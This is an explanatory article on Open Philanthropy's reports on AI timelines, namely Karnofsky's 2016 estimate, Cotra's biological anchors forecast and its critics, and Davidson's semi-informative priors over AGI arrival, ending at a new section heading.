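# Open Philanthropy's reports on AI timelines, brain computation and explosive growth, and their part in its shift toward AI

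## What did Open Philanthropy believe about AI before it wrote these reports?

Open Philanthropy is the former name of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Between June 2020 and June 2021 its staff published five long studies that bear on how soon artificial intelligence might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Some start from the computing power of the human brain, others from the record of AI research since 1956 or from the growth of the world economy. Such estimates, called AI timelines, are probability distributions over when very capable AI will arrive. When the first study came out, the organisation had already treated the risks of advanced AI as a major priority for four years.

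Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and has been independent since June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, and by then it had helped the two donors give away more than $4 billion, as Coefficient Giving (2025) reported. Its causes have included malaria, factory farming and housing policy. It compares causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others already spend on it) and tractability (how much additional funding could help). AI timelines affect that comparison because, other things equal, a risk that may be two centuries away deserves less of this year's attention than one that may be fifteen years away.

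### The estimate of May 2016

Staff took a first, brief look at advanced AI in August 2015. In GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), they wrote that it was highly uncertain when machines would be able to do most human jobs, and argued that with so much at stake, this uncertainty was a reason to prepare. By that reasoning, a funder could work on advanced AI without expecting it soon.

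Nine months later Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put a number on the timing. Karnofsky co-founded the organisation and led it for many years before leaving in 2024. His subject was "transformative AI", by which he meant, roughly, AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways:

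- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- They could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- An AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

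None of the three requires a machine with all the abilities of a person. Karnofsky intended this, because his view of the timing depended on there being many possible routes. He still meant a large change. Open Philanthropy later published a note on the term because most people who heard it imagined something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. The note charts six measures of human wellbeing and power, on which the original industrial revolution made a far bigger difference than the Black Death or the two world wars.

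Karnofsky estimated a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, by 2036. He was fairly, but not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would yield an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%.

Karnofsky began with the obvious evidence and gave it little weight. In the survey he thought most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, AI researchers named the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he suspected that the respondents were answering off the cuff. He thought enthusiasts might lean toward early dates, while people extrapolating from past progress might overlook the money and researchers then entering the field. He also looked at attempts to estimate when affordable computers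 would match the processing power of a brain. He concluded that they might have done so already, and that this was of very limited use for forecasting what AI would be able to do. Two of the later reports build on that comparison.

A long series of conversations with three researchers who were also close friends influenced him more. They were Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. With three colleagues, they were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that humans can do but researchers had not yet reproduced. The list did not look especially long. Many of the problems might share solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error.

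Recent progress also supported this view. In a yearly image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Most of that fall came from deep learning, a general method of fitting very complex models to data, which had also just helped a computer beat one of the world's best Go players. Karnofsky thought it was a real possibility that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar generality, would be enough. The combined subjective guesses of the people working on the list also came to 10% or more.

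The evidence that counted most was therefore the hardest for outsiders to check, as Karnofsky acknowledged. He did not publish the list of problems, and he said his view rested on many undocumented conversations. He did not expect readers to share it unless they built their own trusted relationships with technical advisers or became experts themselves. He also noted that his three main advisers were fairly junior and not a representative sample of the field.

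He said he would have given a number lower than 10% if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, if the people compiling it had made more pessimistic guesses, if surveys had given much later dates, or if there had been clear signs that brain-scale computers were still several decades off. He gave a probability of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years. To the objection that such an extreme forecast needs extreme proof, he replied that two transitions of this size had happened in the past 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. Still, he wrote that there was no solid basis for estimating the likelihood of transformative AI in the coming decades, and that trying to do so might be futile.

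### What followed from the number

The estimate was meant to inform Open Philanthropy's priorities. In the companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced that the organisation would make AI risk a major priority that year and place a larger bet on it than on any other focus area. The bet consisted mostly of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He promised a formal review in about a year.

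The case depended partly on the 10% estimate, in two ways. First, the estimate made the cause more important, because he thought the stakes more than made up for there being only a 10% chance that the work would matter within 20 years. Second, it reduced his doubts about tractability, which had long been his biggest concern. He used to think that AI would look so different by the time it became dangerous that today's technical research would be of no use. That objection is much weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, at least for the scenarios in which it does. He had also come to think that some of the research was worth doing whenever transformative AI arrived.

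Karnofsky listed his reservations at the end of the post. He saw a risk that he and his colleagues were in an "echo chamber", where their closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced what they already believed. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) He also thought that planning for a distant and poorly understood technology might be futile. Catastrophic accidents might prove easy to prevent, and the well-funded AI laboratories might do all the useful work anyway. Publicity could also do harm by encouraging exaggerated media coverage and premature regulation.

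The staff made some effort to hear from people outside their own circle. They asked for conversations with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, looking especially for sceptics, and had held 25 by the time of the post. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. This offers only limited reassurance, because a few prominent researchers they expected to be sceptical declined to talk, and most who agreed had not thought much about the question.

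### From private conversations to published reports

Open Philanthropy had based a large commitment on this estimate, but few people could examine it, and for a while that didn't change. In early 2019, Karnofsky announced a new research function called "worldview investigations" in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. Its staff would pick out debatable views that played a key role in choosing between causes, examine the arguments for and against them, and write up the results so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial likelihood of arriving by 2036. He added that it would be a major benefit if the work changed the organisation's mind.

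The work went slowly because the questions cut across several academic fields and fitted the methods of none, so each analyst had to get up to speed on research in which they would never be truly expert. A year later, Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the team had dropped its other questions about AI risk to concentrate on whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within a couple of decades. Three drafts were well advanced. He called the work crucial to deciding how to divide money between the long-term future and nearer-term causes, and how to divide the long-term share among causes such as AI and pandemics.

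The studies then came out in this order:

- **June 2020:** David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, modelled the growth of the world economy over many millennia.
- **September 2020:** Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the computing power sufficient to do what a brain does.
- **2020 (draft):** Ajeya Cotra, in *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when someone could afford it.
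- **March 2021:** Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what the failure to build human-level AI so far implies about its arrival.
- **June 2021:** Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster.

In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky counted Carlsmith's and Cotra's reports and Davidson's first as work on the likelihood of transformative AI within a couple of decades. He mentioned Roodman's separately as something that might inform future funding. Individual staff members wrote all five reports. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, an Open Philanthropy reading guide that includes four of the reports, warns that the organisation has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagree.

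### Terms the reports use

Davidson describes his March 2021 study as taking an "outside view", a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Suppose a couple want to know how long their new kitchen will take. They can add up the jobs (two days for the plumber, a week for the cabinets, and so on) and get five weeks. This is an inside view, a forecast from a model of how the thing itself works. Or they can take an outside view by asking the neighbours how long their kitchens took, and hear that it was about three months. An outside view relies on the record of similar cases and ignores the details of this one. It helps account for delays nobody planned for, but it depends on finding cases that really are similar, and it is not obvious which cases are similar to the development of AI. Cotra's study is closer to an inside view, because it is based on how much computation AI needs.

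Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. FLOP/s is the number of these that a machine performs each second, so a machine that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a million seconds, or about twelve days, performs 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in all. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is in FLOP/s, and it takes further assumptions to get from there to training compute, which is the total FLOP used to develop an AI system before anyone puts it to use.

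The studies also forecast different events. Davidson's March 2021 report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world rather than by its ability and price. Davidson's June 2021 report is about explosive growth, which means that gross world product, the total output of the world economy, grows by more than 30% a year, compared with about 3% a year since 1900. At 30%, the economy doubles in under three years.

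Transformative AI, AGI and explosive growth can each happen without the others. An AI system that was excellent only at biology might be transformative without being AGI. AGI might exist for years while laws or a shortage of factories kept growth at ordinary rates. Cotra tied transformative AI more closely to explosive growth by using the term for AI that drives world growth to roughly 20–30% a year, so it doesn't mean quite the same in her draft as it did in 2016.

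Davidson chose 2036 as his main forecast date partly so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's 10%, but the two are only loosely comparable. Karnofsky thought that AGI would very likely count as transformative but that transformative AI need not be AGI, so the probability of AGI is closer to a minimum for the probability of transformative AI. Davidson also assumes that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020, which leaves 16 years for it to arrive, whereas Karnofsky had allowed 20.

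Some results would clearly have counted against the 2016 view. Davidson explained, for instance, that if economics gave strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, this would rule out transformative AI, in Cotra's sense, for the whole century. It is less clear whether this or any other finding could have overturned the priority. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that even with a negligible chance of transformative AI within 20 years, he would have kept AI risk as a focus area and only ranked it lower. The commitment was also four years old when the first report appeared, and the people testing the belief behind it worked for the organisation that had acted on it.

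## How did the brain estimate become a forecast?

Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, but this figure gives no date by itself. A computer that fast could run a mind at human speed if somebody already had the right program, but training that program on it might take anywhere from a month to a million years.

Ajeya Cotra tried to supply the missing steps in a 2020 draft, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model" with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much. A transformative model is a single AI model that, run in many copies, would amount to transformative AI. The research group Epoch AI points out in *Grokking bioanchors* that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to get there. The resulting date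 is therefore something like a soft upper limit on when transformative AI arrives by any route.

### From a brain to a training run

The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. If a person becomes most productive about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds (32 years) after birth, a brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s performs 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by then. That is only about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft, at a cost of around $1 million.

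Cotra did not think this would be enough. AI systems need much more practice than people do. The language model GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with some knowledge from evolution, such as how to recognize faces or how language is structured. She multiplied the anchor by about 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, and got 10<sup>27</sup>. Then she lowered the probability she gave to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, because if those were enough, somebody would probably have built a transformative model by then. That raised the median to 10<sup>28</sup>.

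The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, is the computation developers would need if they had to repeat the whole search that produced the human brain. Animals have had neurons for about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Most of these animals have been tiny, so Cotra took a nematode worm, at about 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s, as the average ancestor and assumed that 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors were alive at any time. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>17</sup> times the raw lifetime figure.

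Cotra put most weight on three hypotheses in between, which start from the brain's speed. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times the brain's computation, or 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP for each "subjective second". That is the time the model takes to process what a person processes in one second. By the ratios usual in 2020, a neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. More parameters require more training examples, and Cotra estimated how many from a scaling law that researchers had measured on smaller networks. The training compute is then:

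*FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples*

The middle term, the "effective horizon length", measures how much the model has to do before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, it is about a second. With a horizon of 32 seconds and 22 trillion examples, the product is 7 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, close to the draft's median of 10<sup>31</sup> for short horizons.

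Other abilities may need much longer horizons. People can master a complicated new skill over months, and evolution selected for that ability over whole generations. If a model has to practise learning in the same way, each example could last a year. But predicting what comes next might teach a model most of what it needs, and the rest might take little extra training. Cotra found every value from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

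The last hypothesis still assumes a long horizon but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than whole brains, and researchers might do the same. Cotra was sceptical because she calculated that, if this were true, a model that learned new video games as well as a person might have cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had made one.

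### From computation to a date

Three trends determine when a developer can afford a given amount of computation. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She estimated that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, enough to buy about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Until spending reaches that limit, the computation a developer can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

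If these trends run forward from 2025, ignoring the ceilings Cotra set on cheaper hardware and better algorithms, the medians become affordable in roughly these years:

| Hypothesis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Affordable around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% | 2029 |
| Short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% | 2036 |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% | 2043 |
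| Medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | 2047 |
| Long horizon (weeks to decades) | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% | 2060 |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | 2070s |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% | not this century |

Cotra's model used a wide probability distribution around each median, but the table shows how the weights produce the date. The three hypotheses that require the least computation have 35% of the weight, and the medium horizon has the next 30%. The cumulative weight therefore reaches 50% near the middle of the medium-horizon hypothesis, in the late 2040s. Putting all the weight on the short horizon would move the date to about 2036, and putting it all on the long horizon would move it to about 2060. Cotra wrote that these weights depended on intuitions that may differ from person to person.

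According to Epoch AI, the full calculation gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She put the probability by 2036 at about 15%, a little above Karnofsky's minimum of 10%. She thought the model's probabilities were probably too high for early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She thought they were too low for late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

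### Why Cotra moved the date forward

Two years later, Cotra's median estimate was a decade earlier. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability of transformative AI at about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she had come to think AI would have to do less to be transformative. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because much faster AI research would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Automating one field is easier than automating all of them, so the model could be smaller. She also thought that AI research was unusually well suited to training on short horizons, and that the first transformative models might not have to learn new skills efficiently.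 She gave significant weight to the possibility that training a transformative model would take about as much computation as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain.

Some of the other reasons were corrections. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and had assumed that progress in hardware and algorithms would follow fixed trends, when more investment could speed it up. She also had new evidence, since deep learning had kept improving with scale and scores on several benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected.

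Two developments favored a later forecast. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model implied that larger models need more training examples than Cotra had allowed for. She also wrote in the *Two-year update* that companies had found fewer commercial uses for language models than she had expected.

Much of the shift in Cotra's timelines came from her judgement about which abilities matter, and her reasons did not include any new estimate of the brain's computing power. She acknowledged that what people told her might have influenced that judgement. For two years they had constantly said that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, though she thought almost everyone outside her circle would have said the opposite.

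### Is computation the right thing to count?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method. He expected a new way of building AI to make the calculations irrelevant, much as new knowledge let people build aeroplanes in 1920 that nobody could build in 1900. The blogger Scott Alexander revisited the dispute in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and judged that no such change had occurred. He found that AI had improved mainly through giant data centres and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra's framework assumed. The closest candidate came around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, but Alexander thought it too small to count.

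Yudkowsky's second argument has held up better. He reasoned that if existing methods were not going to succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones before then, so the date would still be earlier than Cotra's. Alexander thinks this was right, although existing methods worked early, rather than new ones replacing them.

Another version of the objection is that data will run out before computation does. One reader of the *Two-year update* cited an estimate of about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text, far fewer than the 22 trillion examples in Cotra's central case. Another reader had already answered this kind of point in the comments on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's 2020 post releasing the draft. That reader said that anyone who believes data is the bottleneck can raise the requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with one for data.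 This preserves the framework only by making it less informative, because the user then has to decide what the bottleneck is, which was the point in dispute.

### Are the anchors arbitrary, and is the range too wide?

The evolution anchor has attracted the most elaborate criticism, partly because some people treated it as a ceiling, an amount of computation that must be enough if all else fails. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that Cotra counted what went on inside animals' brains but not the world around them, which a developer would also have to simulate. *Revisiting the evolution anchor* introduces a review of such criticisms, with estimates ranging from a negligible addition to a total of 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. If anything near the top of that range were necessary, 10<sup>41</sup> would not be a ceiling. Marius Hobbhahn,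 of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead thought the anchor was too high because evolution searches inefficiently, and wanted to cut its weight to 3%.

Alexander replied that the stranger anchors hardly matter, because the high and low ones cancel out. A model that keeps only the brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same dates. This fits the weights in the table, but it also means that the six hypotheses support the median less than they seem to, because the median depended mostly on one judgement about horizons, the quantity Cotra was least sure of. Alexander conceded that the median might have landed in a sensible place by luck.

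The medians also cover a very wide range, thirteen orders of magnitude. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the method but still found it very useful because it puts limits on the date. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the most informative forecast he knew of, though he thought its many assumptions made it less reliable. The arithmetic partly supports him, because thirteen orders of magnitude correspond to only about 45 years when the affordable amount of computation grows exponentially.

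That depends on the growth continuing, as the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, so on this view the forecast mostly restates Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips. Alexander answered that the model is still useful for working out when the growth reaches the threshold. He is right, but the objection shows how much the forecast depends on the growth rates. Cotra gave the requirement a very wide distribution but entered the halving times for prices and algorithms as single numbers. Hobbhahn said in 2022 that this made the model overconfident, and he guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

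### Which inputs were wrong?

In 2025 John Crox compared the forecast with data from Epoch AI. Crox was checking a 2023 model by Davidson, who had extended Cotra's to include AI speeding up AI research, but most of the findings apply to both. Alexander reports them as follows:

- **Spending and prices:** Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on both, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres.
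- **Length of training runs:** They left this out.
- **Algorithms:** They expected efficiency to grow about 1.3-fold a year, and it grew about threefold.
- **Effective compute:** The combined growth in computation and efficiency was 10.7-fold a year, against an expected 3.6-fold.

A tenfold increase takes about 22 months at 3.6-fold growth a year, and less than a year at 10.7-fold. Cotra's trends for the years after 2025 are slower than both, at about 2.5-fold a year. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra's draft had given only an 8% probability to a date that early.

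Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part she had spent least time on. In her main source, the computation needed to match one early image-recognition system halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She lengthened this to two or three years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a transformative task that nobody has yet achieved. This moved her estimate of algorithmic progress in the wrong direction, though it would have been too low even without the adjustment, since halving every 16 months means a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. According to Alexander, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image classifier is an easy one.

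Other forecasters predicted spending less accurately than Cotra did. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her numbers with those from a 2022 tournament that included "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run at the start of 2025 was about $35 million, against Cotra's $1 billion, and they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years.

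Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative" by 5 March.

One prominent forecast now uses METR's measurements in place of the brain estimate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still uses effective compute to predict when AI will be able to replace a leading company's programmers. But its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates the amount required from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can already complete.

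## What does the long failure to build AGI say about when it will arrive?

Cotra's forecast depends on a theory of what it takes to build a powerful AI system, and most of her critics attacked that theory. In his report of March 2021, Davidson tried to make a forecast without such a theory. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. This person has never heard of deep learning or GPT-3, but knows that a serious scientific field has been trying to build AGI ever since, that most experts think it possible in principle, and that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020. Davidson asked how likely this person should think it is that somebody will succeed by the end of 2036.

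In the simplest version of his answer, Davidson treats each calendar year as one attempt to build AGI. After 64 failed attempts, this gives a probability of about 4% that one of the next 16 succeeds. His overall estimate is higher, at 8%, because he also measures effort in other ways.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for a person who knows only that it has risen every day so far. After *d* sunrises in a row, the probability of another is (*d* + 1)/(*d* + 2). Laplace derived this by treating every possible daily chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, then revising those odds after each day. The person would get the same answer by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of days with a sunrise. Without the imaginary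 days, that share would be 100%, even after only three days.

For AGI, the record is 64 years without a success. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives a probability of 1/66 for 2021. If that year fails too, the probability for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all 16 years fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves 16/81, or about 20%, for AGI by 2036.

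This is twice Karnofsky's 10%, and Davidson thought it too high. By the same rule, someone at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, but ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The 64 failures only partly correct this initial overestimate, so the forecast for 2036 is still too optimistic. Davidson saw the same error in guessing that a building that has stood for a month will stand for about one more, when we know before it is built that most buildings last much longer.

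The rule's result also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last, which ought not to matter because the research is the same. Changing the assumed length from one year to two lowers the chance of success in the first decade from 91% to 83%, while changing it to one month raises the chance to 99%.

### A starting point that allows for difficulty

Davidson kept the imaginary observations but let the user decide how many there are and how many of them succeed. His framework needs four inputs:

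- the first-trial probability, written 1/N, which is the probability, judged before any attempt, that the first one succeeds (Laplace's rule uses 1/2)
- the number of virtual successes, *v*, which sets how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate (Laplace's rule uses 1)
- the regime start-time, the date from which failures count
- the trial definition, which states what one attempt is.

When the user chooses these from common sense and comparable cases, the resulting forecast is what he called a semi-informative prior.

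If there are *v* virtual successes and the first-trial probability is 1/N, there must be *v*N imaginary attempts altogether. After *n* real failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is then *v*/(*v*N + *n*). Dividing top and bottom by *v* gives the form in the report:

*E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)*

Here *p* is the true chance of success in a single attempt, which nobody knows, and *E(p)* is the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. (The weights form a beta distribution, a family of curves that includes Laplace's flat one.)

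With one virtual success, the same cancelling as before gives a short formula for the chance of success somewhere in the next *m* attempts:

*m/(N − 1 + n + m)*

Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's 16/81 again. Davidson preferred a first-trial probability of 1/300, so N = 300. With *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, the chance is then 16/379, or 4.2%. The 64 failures lower the estimate for a single year from 1/300 to 1/364, a much smaller change than the fall from 1/2 to 1/66 under Laplace's rule.

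Before any attempt has failed, the formula gives exactly a one-half chance of success within the first N − 1 attempts. Somebody who chose 1/300 in 1956 would therefore have given even odds of AGI by about 2255.

The length of an attempt no longer matters if the user first decides how likely success is over some longer period. Suppose the user gives success a 25% chance in the first 100 years. The first-trial probability must then be about 1/300 if attempts are yearly, or about 1/3,600 if they are monthly. Monthly attempts are twelve times as numerous, but each has about a twelfth of the chance of success, so the forecast for 2036 is 4.2% either way.

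The number of virtual successes represents how sure a person is about the difficulty of AGI before research begins. Suppose they start with an annual chance of 1/100 and then see 50 years of failure. With 0.1 virtual successes, their estimate drops to 1/600, which Davidson thought was too large a reaction to a result that was not very surprising. With 10 virtual successes, even 100 years of failure lower the estimate only to 1/110. He thought that drop was too small, since 100 failures in a row had only a 37% chance if the original estimate was right. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. Going from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 4.2% estimate to 3.6%.

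Moving the start-time within the last century makes little difference to the forecast. Counting from 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, gives 4.1%, and counting from 2000 gives 4.8%. One could argue for starting in 5000 BC, because people have been trying to automate their work since society began. That lowers the forecast to 0.2% if every year counts equally, but technology advances far faster now than it did in the Bronze Age. Davidson therefore tried weighting each year by technological progress, measured by growth in French output per person. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as only 139 modern years, and the forecast is 3.1%.

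### Where does 1/300 come from?

The first-trial probability matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Davidson estimated it using four reference classes, groups of cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He listed 11 such achievements, which took a median of 75 years. He did not use that figure directly because the list leaves out failures. He thought it unreasonable to give a serious field less than about a 3% chance of reaching a central goal within a century, which implies a first-trial probability above 1/3000. An optimist might expect a 50% chance within 50 years, which implies 1/50. His own conservative estimate was a 25% chance within 100 years, which implies 1/300.

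If scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten technologies that could each transform society, giving every one a generous probability would mean predicting several such transformations in quick succession. To avoid this, Davidson capped each technology's probability at 1/100, or 1/300 on stricter assumptions, but he had very little confidence in the exact numbers.

Davidson also used history to set another upper limit on the first-trial probability. He assumed that two past developments had transformed work and society as much as some people expect AGI to, and that the chance of another such transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI in particular must be less likely than a transformation of any kind, so its first-trial probability should be below 1/130. This limit is rough because there are at most two past examples, and possibly none that are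 really comparable.

The best data came from mathematics. The research group AI Impacts studied how long well-known conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year. Davidson considered this the least informative reference class because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He did not use a formula to combine the four. He favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, leaned towards the upper end, and said that if he had to pick one number it would be about 1/300, perhaps higher. He called all his arguments for the range fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. Dividing 1/300 by three lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 1.6%, and multiplying it by three raises the forecast to 8.9%.

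The formulas therefore make the forecast look less dependent on judgement than it is. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success in the first century. Davidson judged this a sensible chance for a serious scientific field, and the 4% follows from that judgement after a modest reduction for the years that have already passed without AGI.

### What can 64 years of failure rule out?

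The size of that deduction is the most useful result in the report. The last column below gives Davidson's forecasts for different first-trial probabilities, with one virtual success and a start in 1956. The middle column applies the same formula to a field that has just begun, so the difference between the columns is the effect of 64 failed trials.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
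|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/200 | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/500 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/2000 | 0.79% | 0.77% |
| 1/3000 | 0.53% | 0.52% |

Failure lowers an optimist's forecast a great deal but hardly changes a sceptic's. A sceptic who starts at 1/1000 ends up at 1.5%, compared with 1.6% if research had only just begun. They expected AGI to take centuries, so 64 years without it doesn't surprise them.

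Davidson used this against the common argument that people have been trying to build AGI for ages without success, so it is very unlikely to happen soon. In his framework, a forecast below about 5% has to come mainly from a belief, held before anyone tried, that AGI would be extremely hard, rather than from the failure since. Starting from Laplace's even odds, it would take nearly 1,600 years of failure to lower the chance of AGI in the next 16 years to 1%.

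The failures do rule out great confidence that AGI is close. If the model counts one attempt per year from 1956 and uses one virtual success, the forecast cannot go above 20%, however easy a person thought the problem was at the start. An optimist can avoid much of this reduction only by arguing that the early decades hardly counted, perhaps because computers were too weak. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives 12% if the count starts in 1956 and 19% if it starts in 2000.

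Failure might also be a sign that AGI is impossible. Davidson tested this by giving impossibility a 20% probability in 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability of impossibility rises only to 23% by 2020, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the probability of impossibility rises to 67%, because decades of failure would be unlikely if AGI were possible and that easy to build. He thought such a large shift implausible and took it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

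All of this uses only the fact that nobody has succeeded. A sceptic in 2021 could have added that the best AI systems were still far from AGI, which is evidence that the person in isolation doesn't have. Davidson agreed that this made his forecasts for the next few years too high. He suggested that anyone who felt able to rule out AGI until, say, the end of 2025 should count those years as failures too. In the yearly version, that leaves 11 attempts instead of 16 and lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 2.9%.

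### Research is not a series of coin tosses

The framework assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, even though researchers build on earlier work. Davidson discussed this objection at length in his reply to a joint review by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

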